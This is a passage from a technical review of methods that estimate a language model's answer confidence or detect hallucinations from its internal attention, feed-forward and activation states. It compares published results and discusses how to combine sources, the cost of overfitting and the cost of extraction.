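The second term is B's contribution. It is zero when d2 = ρd1, because B's score then rises on right answers only as much as its correlation with A would predict.

Suppose A has an AUROC of 0.80 and B has an AUROC of 0.75. Then d1 is 1.19 and d2 is 0.95.

| Correlation within each class | AUROC of the best combination |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.860 |
| 0.3 | 0.829 |
| 0.5 | 0.814 |
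| 0.8 | 0.800 |
| 0.95 | 0.824 |

At a correlation of 0.8, B adds practically nothing, even though B on its own is far better than chance. At higher correlations the gain returns because the best weight on B becomes negative. The two scores now share most of their random variation, so subtracting some of B's score cancels noise in A's score. This gain is fragile because it depends on the correlation staying the same on new data.

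A source at chance level can help through the same mechanism. If B has an AUROC of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5 with A, the combination reaches 0.834. For example, both scores might depend on question length, which in this case is unrelated to correctness. The estimator can then use B to correct A for length. This could be how attention states help on TriviaQA, though no experiment has tested it.

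The correlation must be measured separately among right answers and among wrong answers. Pooling them raises the correlation because both scores are higher on right answers. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 within each group becomes about 0.45 in an even mix of the two, and using 0.45 in the formula would make B look less useful than it is.

Each source after the second usually adds less than the one before it. If every score has an AUROC of 0.80 and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, combining two scores gives 0.834, three gives 0.849, and no number of them can exceed 0.883. In InternalInspector's table, however, the third source added slightly more accuracy than the second, which the formula allows when correlations are unequal. That third source is a sum or difference of the other two, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

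Real scores aren't exactly normal, and the formula covers only weighted sums of two finished scores. An estimator that takes the original vectors as input can do better if correctness depends on how the sources interact, as with the matching coins. It can also do worse, because it has far more weights to learn.

### Redundancy among attention heads

Van Dijk's study measures redundancy, but within one source rather than between sources. For each attention head, his detector measures how far the attention weights depart from an even spread over the available tokens, then averages this number over the answer. It passes the averages to a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which pushes many of the regression's coefficients to exactly zero.

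For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, the detector's AUROC was 0.858 with all 672 heads. Van Dijk then removed the heads with the largest regression weights. The AUROC was 0.857 without the top 5, 0.853 without the top 10, 0.862 without the top 20 and 0.872 without the top 50. Removing the top 50 did not lower the AUROC, which suggests that other heads carry much the same signal.

The rise to 0.872 is probably not a real improvement. In the study's main results, the AUROC for the same model and dataset is 0.835, so two versions of nearly the same experiment differ by 0.023, more than the 0.014 gained by removing heads. The drop to 0.844 after removing all the middle layers is also smaller than that difference.

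A lasso penalty makes this kind of result likely. When two heads carry nearly the same signal, the penalty tends to keep one and give the other a weight near zero. If the first head is removed, a regression fitted to the remaining heads can use the second. A large weight therefore shows that the detector used a head, but the detector might work as well without that head. The same caution applies when researchers judge whole sources by their weights in a joint estimator.

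### What extra inputs cost

The two-score formula assumes that the estimator knows the best weights. In practice it has to learn them from labelled answers, and each extra input brings more weights to get wrong. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. With N examples, and with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the difference between true and estimated usable information is at most

4R + 2L√(2 log(1/δ)/N)

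Here L is a limit on the size of the log loss, and R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family of estimators can fit random noise on N examples. R is larger for richer families and typically shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The result is only an upper limit on the error, so it explains why a larger estimator needs more data but not how much more a second source will require in a given case.

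A small calculation gives a better idea of the size. Suppose that each source supplies 100 numbers, rescaled so that they all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated within each class. The estimator's weight for each number is the difference between its average among right answers and its average among wrong answers. With n answers of each kind, every weight has a random error with variance 2/n. For p numbers, the errors add about 2p/n to the squared length of the list of weights, mostly in directions that say nothing about correctness. The separation falls from d to roughly

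d²/√(d² + 2p/n)

The next table applies this to the earlier example with a correlation of 0.3, where A alone can reach 0.800 and both sources together can reach 0.829. Using A alone requires learning 100 weights, and using both requires learning 200.

| Labelled answers, half of them right | AUROC with A alone | AUROC with A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.667 | 0.658 |
| 200 | 0.706 | 0.702 |
| 300 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
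| 1,000 | 0.771 | 0.786 |
| 10,000 | 0.797 | 0.824 |
| Unlimited | 0.800 | 0.829 |

With fewer than about 300 labelled answers, adding the second source makes confidence estimates worse, although it contains useful information that A lacks. With 1,000 answers, the gain is still only half what it would be with unlimited data.

Hewitt and colleagues explicitly set aside the difficulty of learning from limited examples, because their theory concerns the best estimator in a family and not how many examples it takes to find it. A conditional probing score from a small training set therefore reflects both the usable information in B and the difficulty of learning to use it. Giving the second probe a block of zeros keeps the number of inputs equal, but it doesn't equalise this difficulty, since weights on a constant zero can't fit accidental patterns.

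In this calculation, the break-even point is about three labelled answers for each number that a source supplies. Full vectors of 4,096 numbers would therefore require roughly 12,000 answers, six times as many as Ni and colleagues used in their main experiments. Real estimators should need fewer, because penalties on the weights limit overfitting and the useful signal may lie in a few directions. The break-even point also depends on how much B adds. If the correlation in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.3, A would still reach 0.800 alone, but the two sources together would need about 1,500 labelled answers instead of 300 to match it.

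## Choosing sources for the task

A developer who can read only one source might want to choose it by the type of question alone. Beigi and colleagues argue that feed-forward states matter most when a task centres on factual information, and that attention states matter most when it requires close use of context, as in reading comprehension. Their own scores fit this rule well, but results from other methods fit it only loosely.

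### The pattern in InternalInspector

The next table shows how many points higher InternalInspector's accuracy is with feed-forward states than with attention states. The last column makes the same comparison with activation states added to each.

| Dataset | Group | Alone | Each with activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Factual | +19.9 | +11.1 |
| MMLU | Factual | +18.2 | +9.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense | +3.2 | +8.9 |
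| BoolQ | Commonsense | +10.1 | +10.1 |
| SQuAD | Reading | −11.3 | −13.1 |
| OpenBookQA | Reading | −13.0 | −11.2 |

For each of the six datasets, the same source does better in both columns. The columns come from separately trained estimators, so one unlucky training run can't explain the pattern. The evidence is weakest for commonsense questions. On CommonsenseQA, no single source beats temperature scaling, and feed-forward states show a clear advantage only when combined with activation states.

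The group names may also be wrong for some datasets. BoolQ includes a Wikipedia passage with every question, while the "book" in OpenBookQA is a list of elementary science facts that researchers often leave out of the prompt. Beigi and colleagues don't say what their prompts contained. If the prompts included the BoolQ passages, the 10-point lead for feed-forward states came on a reading task. If they left out the science facts, the 13-point lead for attention states came on a task with nothing to read. Only TriviaQA, MMLU and SQuAD clearly belong in the groups the rule puts them in.

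In an appendix, Beigi and colleagues model confidence as a mixture of two parts, one for whether the language model has the required knowledge and one for whether it reasons correctly. The derivation merges all the internal states into a single yes-or-no signal, so it does not distinguish attention from feed-forward states and cannot explain why different tasks favor different sources.

### The same comparison with entropies

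Yang and colleagues trained TriLens on residual-stream entropies combined with either attention or feed-forward entropies, but not on attention or feed-forward entropies alone. These pairs allow a comparison like the one in the last column above. Three of their benchmarks are what they call context-grounded: SQuAD2.0, which adds unanswerable questions to SQuAD; HotpotQA; and HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated answers. The fourth, TriviaQA, is closed-book, meaning that the model gets no text to consult. The table shows the AUROC of the feed-forward pair minus that of the attention pair.

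| Dataset | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | −0.004 | −0.021 | −0.005 |
| SQuAD2.0 | −0.008 | −0.001 | −0.004 |
| HotpotQA | −0.013 | −0.002 | +0.007 |
| TriviaQA | −0.023 | +0.011 | +0.011 |

Picking attention for the context-grounded benchmarks and feed-forward for TriviaQA gives the better pair in 10 of the 12 cases. Always picking attention is right in 9, so knowing the task helps in only one more case. The rule is wrong for Gemma-2 on TriviaQA, the one closed-book benchmark, where attention has its largest lead for that model.

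On SQuAD2.0, the attention pair is ahead for all three models, as the rule predicts. But its leads are only 0.001 to 0.008, and the estimators' scores have standard deviations of 0.004 to 0.006 across seeds. On TriviaQA, the gaps for Gemma-2 and Llama-3 are larger than this variation, but they point in opposite directions.

Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to the model rather than the task. They write that the attention pair is stronger on Gemma-2, and the feed-forward pair "on Llama-3 and part of Qwen2.5". Their table supports the claim about Gemma-2, where the attention pair is better in all four comparisons. On Llama-3, however, each pair is better in two, and the feed-forward pair leads by only 0.002 on average. Choosing the better pair for each model, regardless of task, would be right in 9 of the 12 cases, the same as always choosing the attention pair.

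Their proposed explanation is about how well the model's output step can decode each sublayer's output. Gemma-2 alternates between full attention and attention to a limited window of recent tokens, which they suggest might make its attention outputs easier to decode. They can't test this with only three models. The explanation would also apply mainly to methods like theirs, which pass every vector through the output step, and not to an estimator that reads the vectors directly.

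The dataset has a more regular effect on which layer works best. Yang and colleagues also scored the residual stream's entropy one layer at a time. On SQuAD2.0, the best layer came early in every model: the 5th of 28 in Qwen2.5, the 12th of 32 in Llama-3 and the 3rd of 42 in Gemma-2. On TriviaQA, it was the last layer or the one before it. The best layer also came at the end on HotpotQA, even though that dataset supplies context for its answers, so depth doesn't separate reading from recall either. Still, a developer who compares attention and feed-forward states at one fixed layer could mistake a difference in depth for a difference between sources.

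### Feed-forward layers as memories

Beigi and colleagues explain their pattern with an idea from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), who described transformer feed-forward layers as key-value memories. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, write the output of a feed-forward sublayer as

m = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

Here x is the vector that enters the sublayer, and f is its activation function. Each key k is a list of weights that matches some pattern in the input, and the value v is the vector that the sublayer adds when the match is strong. A key might match text about the capital of France, and its value might make "Paris" more likely. Keys and values are fixed after training, so the sublayer can contribute information that isn't in the prompt.

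Attention sublayers draw on the prompt instead. Some of their heads, called copying heads, tend to make the tokens they attend to more likely in the output. We would therefore expect signs of successful recall in feed-forward states and signs of successful reading in attention states.

The place where a model stores knowledge need not be the best place to detect a wrong answer. Knowledge is stored in the weights, which are the same for every question, while an estimator needs a signal that varies with correctness. A memory that holds a false fact may return it just as strongly as a true one. An estimator can also succeed without detecting recall, for example by identifying topics on which the model is usually wrong.

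What a source contains also depends on the token position. If a feed-forward sublayer retrieves a fact at the word "France", only attention can carry that fact to the end of the prompt, where InternalInspector reads its states. So attention states at the last token can contain recalled facts, and feed-forward states there can depend on text that attention brought from a passage.

Causal experiments give another reason not to assume that the best place to use a model's knowledge is where that knowledge is located. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best layer for changing a fact is the one where a causal test locates it. They found that the location gave essentially no guidance about which layer to edit. Their work concerns editing facts, not estimating confidence, but the key-value explanation relies on a similar inference from where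 knowledge is to where to intervene or measure.

### Memory against the retrieved text

ReDeEP detects errors in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. The model can then draw on both the documents and its own memory, and its response can be wrong if memory overrides a correct document. Sun and colleagues argue that a detector should measure separately how much the model uses each, because a single internal state mixes the two.

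To compute its external context score, ReDeEP averages, for each head and response token, the final-layer hidden states of the 10% of document tokens with the highest attention weights. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the response token's own final-layer state. The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward sublayer contributes. ReDeEP converts the residual stream just before and just after the sublayer into probability distributions over the vocabulary, then calculates how far the two differ. It adds up the knowledge scores of selected layers, subtracts the weighted context scores of selected heads, and treats a high result as a sign of hallucination.

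On Llama-2-7B-chat, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. In the later layers, the knowledge scores were higher for hallucinated responses. A feed-forward signal can be useful in a reading task because the model shouldn't be relying on memory in such a task. The key-value idea therefore doesn't imply that feed-forward states suit only factual questions.

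Sun and colleagues then replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the outputs of five later feed-forward sublayers by ten. Both changes altered the model's loss on truthful responses more than the same changes to nearby heads and sublayers did, so these components affect whether the model can produce a truthful response. But the experiment doesn't show that their ordinary outputs are the best predictors of an error, and multiplying outputs by ten takes the model far from ordinary operation.

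Another of their checks helps in choosing between attention quantities. In hallucinated responses, they looked for the part of the document that the model had attended to most. According to GPT-4o, the model had attended to the right information but failed to use it 77.5% of the time. Judged by attention weights alone, many of these failures would look like successful reading. The context score can catch them because it also compares the attended text with what the model then wrote.

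The ablation by Sun and colleagues covers three Llama models, two datasets and two versions of ReDeEP. The context score had a higher AUROC than the knowledge score in 9 of the 12 cases, in line with the rule for reading tasks. Combining the two scores gave a higher AUROC than the better single score in all 12 cases, with gains of 0.002 to 0.104 and an average of 0.038. Sun and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between runs.

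Both gains above 0.1 come from the version that works on chunks of text. It uses attention weights to match parts of the response to parts of the document, then uses a separate embedding model, a network that turns text into vectors, to compare their wording. Part of its "attention" signal therefore comes from outside the language model. The token version needs no second model, and its average gain is 0.023. The smallest gain, 0.002, occurs where the weight chosen in validation for the context score was only 0.1, so the combined score was close to the knowledge score alone.

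Activation vectors can still compete with these scores on reading tasks. On RAGTruth, a set of responses in which people marked the hallucinations, SAPLMA came within 0.025 of the token-level context score for all three models. On the other dataset, Dolly, it scored between 0.502 and 0.605, close to guessing for two of the models. *SEReDeEP* (2025) builds on the same two scores, so it relies on the same assumption that attention heads handle the documents and feed-forward sublayers supply the memory.

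### Facts from a knowledge graph

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) pair an attention signal with another signal for a similar reason. Their system retrieves facts from a knowledge graph as triples, such as a film, the relation "release year" and 2001. They suspect that a model may concentrate its attention on the most obvious triples, or attend to the right ones without incorporating their meaning.

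Their attention signal is the share of attention on triples that link the question to the answer, minus the share on everything else. Their alignment signal is the highest cosine similarity between each answer token's hidden state and any relevant triple, as encoded by the same model. They present the alignment signal as a check on the feed-forward layers, but hidden states also include attention outputs. They combined the signals with a classifier based on decision trees and tested it on simple questions about films.

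| Inputs to the classifier | AUROC, Llama-2-7B | AUROC, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention signal | 0.550 | 0.507 |
| Alignment signal | 0.632 | 0.633 |
| Both | 0.657 | 0.673 |
| Both, plus surface features of the answer | 0.833 | 0.851 |

The attention signal is weaker than the alignment signal here, although the task depends on supplied facts. On Qwen2.5-7B, it is barely better than guessing, but adding it to the alignment signal raises AUROC by 0.040.

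A breakdown of 5,000 Llama-2-7B answers suggests how this can happen. Answers with more attention on the linking triples were wrong more often when alignment was high (9.5% against 5.0%), but less often when alignment was low (10.9% against 22.2%). Whether more attention indicates a higher risk of error therefore depends on alignment. A tree-based classifier can learn this dependence, but a simple weighted sum can't.

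Surface features of the answer, such as length, repetition and punctuation, raise AUROC by about 0.18 on each model, far more than the pairing does. A developer should therefore check what these easily computed features achieve before concluding that a second internal source is worthwhile.

A more serious obstacle to using this detector is that both signals depend on the linking triples, which Li, Han and colleagues find by tracing paths from the question to the reference answer. In ordinary use, nobody has the reference answer. The result shows that two signals can complement each other under controlled conditions, but the detector would need another way to select the triples before deployment.

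### Which source to try first

Feed-forward states are a reasonable first choice for questions that a model must answer from memory. They did best on both of InternalInspector's factual datasets, and feed-forward entropies were the more useful addition on TriviaQA for two of the three models in TriLens. When the answer should come from a supplied text, attention states have performed better. A score like ReDeEP's, which also checks whether the attended text reached the response, is a good alternative. For commonsense questions without a passage, there is too little evidence to favor either kind of state.

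Choosing the wrong source hurts performance much more in some methods than in others. In InternalInspector, the worse of the two sources, used alone, was 3 to 20 points less accurate than the better one. In TriLens, choosing the worse source to pair with the residual stream never lowered AUROC by more than 0.023. A developer who plans to use one source of full vectors can therefore use the task to decide which to try first, but should still test the others on validation data. One pass through the language model produces all three sources, and Beigi and colleagues trained InternalInspector in under four hours on two A100 graphics processors, so comparing sources takes little effort relative to collecting labelled answers.

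## Choosing how to join the sources

After choosing their sources, developers have to decide where in the estimator to combine them. They can feed all the vectors to one classifier, or train a classifier on each source and merge the scores. Either way, they can shrink the sources first by keeping only some neurons and layers or by replacing each vector with a few statistics.

### Concatenation

Concatenation means joining the vectors end to end and training one classifier on the result. For a single layer of Llama-2-7B, the attention, feed-forward and activation states at one token together contain 12,288 numbers. A classifier with a hidden layer can learn relationships between sources, for example that an attention signal matters only when a feed-forward signal is weak.

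The drawback is that connecting all 393,216 numbers from the 32 layers to a first hidden layer of 512 units takes about 201 million weights, far too many to learn reliably from a few thousand labelled answers.

Differences in scale bias training toward the source with larger values, because most classifiers penalize large weights. If one source's values are ten times smaller than another's, its weights must be ten times larger to have the same effect, and a squared penalty on them is a hundred times larger. The source with larger values is often the activation state, because it is a running sum. Rescaling every input to the same variance removes this bias.

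### Selecting neurons and layers first

A developer can also make the concatenated vector smaller by choosing what goes into it. In *Detecting Hallucination in Large Language Models Through Deep Internal Representation Analysis*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called MHAD. They store vectors just before the model starts its answer and when it produces the token that ends it. For each layer and moment, they train a probe to predict whether the answer is wrong. They rank the probe's weights by size and keep the vector entries with the largest weights, until those weights make up a chosen share of the total squared weight. They also keep only the layers whose probes do best on validation data. A four-layer network then makes the prediction from the remaining entries.

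MHAD joins layers and moments, but Zhang and colleagues built a separate version for each of the three sources and never combined them. The table shows each version's AUROC on 500 test questions, which the models had to answer from memory.

| Model | Attention | Feed-forward | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.773 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.720 |
| LLaMA3-Instruction-8B | 0.784 | 0.767 | 0.754 |
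| Vicuna-7B | 0.777 | 0.757 | 0.765 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.788 | 0.787 | 0.796 |

Attention averages 0.772 and the other two sources average 0.762 each, so the three perform nearly equally well. The researchers don't report how much the scores vary between runs. When they applied the same detectors to HaluEval without retraining, the best source changed for four of the five models.

Zhang and colleagues also added MHAD's steps one at a time for the attention version. A classifier that reads one layer at the end of the answer averages 0.744 over the five models. The average rises to 0.756 with selected neurons from all the layers, to 0.767 after dropping the weaker layers, and to 0.772 after adding the vectors from before the answer. The total gain of 0.028 comes from using one source better and is nearly three times the average gap between sources. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from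 selecting neurons, because that step also adds the other layers.

A good control for selection is to pick the same number of neurons at random. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that classifiers using selected neurons beat those using random ones for every model and test set, often by more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Its neurons are the individual units inside a feed-forward sublayer (the f(x · k) terms in the key-value formula), whereas MHAD selects coordinates of a sublayer's or layer's output. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) also includes random neurons in its tests on medical questions, along with a probe that selects its inputs during training through a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero.

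Selecting features can also narrow the performance gap between sources. In *NeuroActiSep* (2026), probes on selected feed-forward neurons performed about as well as probes on the residual stream when both used the same number of features. A developer who finds that one source performs much better than another should therefore check whether the weaker one did worse because the estimator took too many inputs from it.

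Ranking neurons by weight has the same scale problem as a weight penalty. A neuron with small values needs a large weight to have much effect, so without rescaling it can rank above a more useful neuron with larger values.

### Sources as image channels

Beigi and colleagues keep all the numbers but use an estimator that needs far fewer weights. Their method, InternalInspector, arranges the numbers in a three-channel input, where each row is a layer and each column is a hidden dimension (one position in the vector). The estimator, ResNet-18, slides small filters over this input.

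The standard ResNet-18 starts with 64 filters, each covering 7 rows, 7 columns and every channel. A third source adds a channel, which means 49 more weights per filter, or 3,136 in a network of about 11 million. Each source adds 67 million weights in the concatenation example above. InternalInspector's full-set estimator is barely larger than its single-source estimators, so the number of weights can't explain much of the full set's lead.

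Two of the three axes suit this treatment. Neighbouring rows are consecutive layers, and the three channels line up because the model adds the attention and feed-forward states to the activation state dimension by dimension. The columns are less suitable because hidden dimensions have no natural order. Shuffling all 4,096 of them and rearranging the model's weights to match would leave the function it computes unchanged. Dimensions 500 and 501 are therefore adjacent only by accident, unlike neighbouring pixels in a photograph, which usually belong to the same object.

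A filter also applies the same weights at every column, so it can't learn that dimension 500 predicts errors and dimension 3,000 doesn't. A linear probe can learn this easily. By the end of a standard ResNet-18, the sheet has shrunk to 128 positions along the hidden axis, and the network averages over them, which removes most of the remaining information about where a pattern occurred.

Beigi and colleagues compared this encoder with a transformer encoder and suggest that the convolutional one did better because of its "adeptness at capturing the local structure of internal states". They don't explain why there would be local structure among hidden dimensions. The results are also closer than the paper suggests. The convolutional encoder was more accurate on three datasets (CommonsenseQA, SQuAD and OpenBookQA), and the transformer on the other three (TriviaQA, MMLU and BoolQ). On average,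 the convolutional encoder was ahead by 1.4 points, and its calibration error was lower on five of the six datasets.

A simple way to test whether the order of the dimensions matters is to shuffle the columns once, use the same shuffle for every example, and retrain. If accuracy doesn't change, the order contributed nothing, and any useful local structure lies between layers and sources.

The training loss made a much bigger difference than the encoder. Removing the contrastive term lowered the full set's average accuracy from 0.790 to 0.627, below the 0.657 that feed-forward states alone reached with the term. Copying the three-channel input without the loss is therefore unlikely to reproduce the published gain.

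### Why joint training can lose to one source

Concatenation and channel stacking both train one network on all the sources at once. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) showed in *What Makes Training Multi-Modal Classification Networks Hard?* that such a network often does worse than one trained on the best single source, even though it could ignore the others. They trained networks to recognise human actions in Kinetics, a collection of video clips. A network trained only on the frames was right 72.6% of the time. Adding optical flow, an estimate of the motion between frames, lowered this to 71.3%, and adding sound as well lowered it to 70.0%.

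The joint networks generally did better than the single-input ones on the training clips but worse on new ones, so they were overfitting. One reason was their size, since a network with frames and sound had nearly twice as many parameters as one with frames alone. The other was that joint training puts both inputs on the same schedule, even though the sound network overfitted much more than the frames network. Training long enough to learn from the frames leads to overfitting on the sound. When Wang and colleagues stopped training early, the joint network hadn't learned enough from the frames.

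Their remedy, Gradient-Blending, gives each input its own classifier and loss, alongside a classifier that reads everything. For each one, they measure how much the validation loss falls over a stretch of training (G) and how much the gap between training and validation loss grows (O). Each loss then gets a weight proportional to

G / O²

Suppose two sources each lower the validation loss by 0.10, but the gap grows by 0.05 for the first and 0.20 for the second. Their weights are then in the ratio 40 to 2.5, so the first gets 16 times the weight of the second. On Kinetics, the weights were 0.63 for frames, 0.01 for sound and 0.36 for the joint classifier.

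The next table compares this with other remedies for networks that use frames and sound. The first two columns show accuracy in percent, and the last shows mean average precision, where higher is also better.

| Training method | Kinetics (actions) | mini-Sports (sports) | mini-AudioSet (sound events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single input | 72.6 | 62.7 | 29.1 |
| Plain joint training | 71.7 | 60.2 | 36.5 |
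| Pre-training each input separately | 71.7 | 61.3 | 37.4 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units) | 72.9 | 61.4 | 36.7 |
| Extra losses with equal weights | 70.8 | 62.1 | 37.7 |
| Gradient-Blending | 74.7 | 62.8 | 37.8 |

Plain joint training already easily outperforms training on a single input on mini-AudioSet, where both inputs are informative. On mini-Sports, even the best remedy beats frames alone by only 0.1 points. Better training can keep a weak source from hurting performance without making that source more informative. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) repeats the explanation about overfitting rates and lists a second remedy, which adds a loss term that balances the inputs' contributions.

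It is unclear how well Gradient-Blending would work on internal states. Its formula assumes that the inputs overfit in unrelated ways, and Wang and colleagues say that blending helps very little otherwise. Attention, feed-forward and activation states come from the same pass over the same text, so their overfitting may well be related. InternalInspector also mixes its sources in the first layer, so it has no separate branches to weight. A simpler option is to give each source its own penalty strength, chosen on validation data. Developers can also train a separate detector for each source, so that each has its own training schedule.

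### One detector per source

Miyazato and colleagues take this approach further in EnsemHalDet by training a separate detector for every attention head and every layer. Each detector is a logistic regression trained on that head's output or that layer's hidden state, averaged over all the tokens of the answer. This gives 1,280 head detectors and 40 layer detectors each for Llama-3.2-11B and Pixtral-12B, and 784 and 28 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

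They split the validation data into two halves to choose among the detectors. They rank the detectors on the first half and keep the best 30 for heads and the best 10 for layers. They then build the ensemble greedily on the second half, adding whichever detector raises AUROC most, until no detector raises it further or the ensemble has ten members. Then they train another logistic regression on the members' outputs, a step called stacking.

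The table gives the mean and standard deviation of AUROC over five runs. MIND, like SAPLMA, is an older method that uses hidden states. The MHAD rows come from Miyazato and colleagues' re-implementation.

| Method | Llama, CRAG-MM | Qwen, CRAG-MM | Pixtral, CRAG-MM | Llama, MMMU-Pro | Qwen, MMMU-Pro | Pixtral, MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.817 ± 0.023 | 0.797 ± 0.023 | 0.730 ± 0.045 | 0.850 ± 0.026 | 0.615 ± 0.076 | 0.791 ± 0.015 |
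| MIND | 0.822 ± 0.011 | 0.830 ± 0.018 | 0.750 ± 0.021 | 0.866 ± 0.039 | 0.686 ± 0.047 | 0.801 ± 0.034 |
| MHAD, attention | 0.850 ± 0.019 | 0.867 ± 0.012 | 0.784 ± 0.012 | 0.870 ± 0.033 | 0.751 ± 0.055 | 0.822 ± 0.034 |
| MHAD, hidden states | 0.838 ± 0.028 | 0.849 ± 0.011 | 0.763 ± 0.033 | 0.889 ± 0.023 | 0.707 ± 0.056 | 0.792 ± 0.046 |
| MHAD, feed-forward | 0.830 ± 0.029 | 0.855 ± 0.020 | 0.777 ± 0.038 | 0.874 ± 0.040 | 0.742 ± 0.050 | 0.810 ± 0.042 |
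| EnsemHalDet, heads | 0.843 ± 0.020 | 0.871 ± 0.021 | 0.800 ± 0.029 | 0.857 ± 0.036 | 0.740 ± 0.036 | 0.802 ± 0.030 |
| EnsemHalDet, hidden states | 0.860 ± 0.013 | 0.864 ± 0.012 | 0.817 ± 0.013 | 0.860 ± 0.036 | 0.762 ± 0.021 | 0.826 ± 0.027 |
| EnsemHalDet, both | 0.849 ± 0.021 | 0.874 ± 0.019 | 0.818 ± 0.021 | 0.854 ± 0.035 | 0.748 ± 0.037 | 0.802 ± 0.030 |

The mixed ensemble beats the hidden-state ensemble only for Qwen (by 0.010) and Pixtral (by 0.001) on CRAG-MM, and both leads are smaller than the standard deviations. Yet the abstract says that EnsemHalDet "consistently outperforms prior methods and single-detector models" and credits the result to combining diverse signals. The mixed ensemble beats every older method only in the same two columns. Picking the best of the three EnsemHalDet rows in each column gives the method five wins out of six, but that choice uses the test scores,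 and in three of those wins the best row uses hidden states alone.

The mixed ensemble had access to the same ten hidden-state detectors as the better ensemble, so it could have matched it. It did worse, probably because there was so little data for selecting detectors. Selection used half of the validation data, which is about 194 answers for CRAG-MM and fewer than 90 for MMMU-Pro, and the models answered only about one question in five correctly. With so few correct answers, a mediocre detector can score very well by chance, and this is more likely to happen among 30 head detectors than among 10 layer detectors.

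Pixtral's results on MMMU-Pro look like an extreme case. Miyazato and colleagues tried four ways of joining the detectors, and in all four the mixed sources had the same score and standard deviation as attention heads alone. Either the selection never picked a hidden-state detector in five runs, or the table contains a copying error. In both cases, this column provides no evidence about mixing sources.

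The next table averages their comparison of joining methods over the six columns.

| Joining method | Heads | Hidden states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.779 | 0.820 | not applicable |
| Concatenated features | 0.768 | 0.826 | 0.808 |
| Plain average of outputs | 0.818 | 0.830 | 0.823 |
| Weighted average of outputs | 0.820 | 0.830 | 0.822 |
| Stacking | 0.819 | 0.832 | 0.824 |

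Merging outputs improves on the best single attention head by about 0.04, but it helps hidden states by only 0.01. Each head captures a small part of what an attention sublayer does, so combining several adds more. When both sources are used, stacking beats concatenation by 0.017, or by only 0.007 without the suspicious Pixtral column. Stacking is hardly better than a plain average, which needs no extra training. There are exceptions to Miyazato and colleagues' claim that ensembles beat single detectors and concatenation in all settings. For Qwen on MMMU-Pro, the best single head scored 0.749 and the stacked heads 0.740.

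How the researchers prepared the hidden states mattered more than any of this. They compress each one to the size of a head's output with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original numbers with a smaller set of weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation as possible. The stacked hidden states outperform the stacked heads only with this compression. Without it, their AUROC is 0.04 to 0.09 lower and they do worse than the heads in all six columns, which would make attention look like the better source. Overfitting is the likely cause, because the uncompressed vectors have 3,584 or 4,096 numbers, more than the roughly 3,100 training answers for CRAG-MM or 1,400 for MMMU-Pro.

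Separate detectors also can't use a signal that exists only in the relationship between sources, like the matching coins, because each detector has already reduced its source to a single score. Stacking them requires labelled answers that the detectors haven't trained on. Otherwise, a detector that has memorised its training answers will score almost perfectly on them, and the final regression will give it too much weight.

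### Reducing each source to a few statistics

Developers with few labelled answers can replace each vector or table of weights with statistics such as its length or entropy, as Yang and colleagues do. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* does this with a separate model that reads the finished answer. Singh, Paudel and Roy record the length of the residual stream and of the feed-forward output at each layer. For each attention head, they record how much attention goes to the source document and how widely the attention is spread. With Qwen2.5-7B as the separate model, these and some other signals give 1,647 features, compared with 100,352 numbers for a single source's vectors at one token. Four classifiers use the features, and a logistic regression combines their outputs.

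On RAGTruth, the best AUROC for each of seven reader models was between 0.814 and 0.837, well above the 0.733 and 0.746 that the researchers cite for ReDeEP. They didn't test the sources separately, so the improvement may not come from joining them. The features also include word overlap with the document and the score of another hallucination detector. The researchers note that the two attention statistics account for over 88% of the feature importance in one of the classifiers, a random forest. But with Qwen2.5-7B those statistics make up 1,568 of the 1,647 features, or 95%, so a large share is expected.

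Statistics discard a vector's direction, and two vectors of equal length can mean different things. A statistic's relation to correctness can also depend on the kind of text. Singh and colleagues trained on documents cut to 1,200 characters, then tested on a collection whose documents average about 3,000. Six to nine of the signals reversed their relation to correctness, depending on the reader model. The length of the feed-forward output vector reversed for all seven models.

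### What extraction costs

Reading internal states takes far longer than classifying them. In Miyazato and colleagues' measurements, generating an answer took 2.51 seconds with no detector, 3.10 seconds when collecting head outputs, 4.62 seconds when collecting hidden states, and 5.22 seconds when collecting both. The classifiers took less than 0.002 seconds. Adding head outputs to hidden states therefore adds 0.6 seconds per answer, and the resulting ensemble usually scores lower.

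Much of a detector's running time depends on how many tokens it uses and how well its code is written. MHAD, which needs only the first and last tokens, took 2.95 seconds with hidden states, while SAPLMA took 3.77 seconds even though it uses just one vector.

The vectors take a manageable amount of storage. All three stacks for one token of Llama-2-7B take up about 0.8 megabytes at two bytes per number, so 10,000 training answers need about 8 gigabytes at one token per answer. Storing every token of 100-token answers would take a hundred times as much, but a developer who only wants the average can keep a running total instead.

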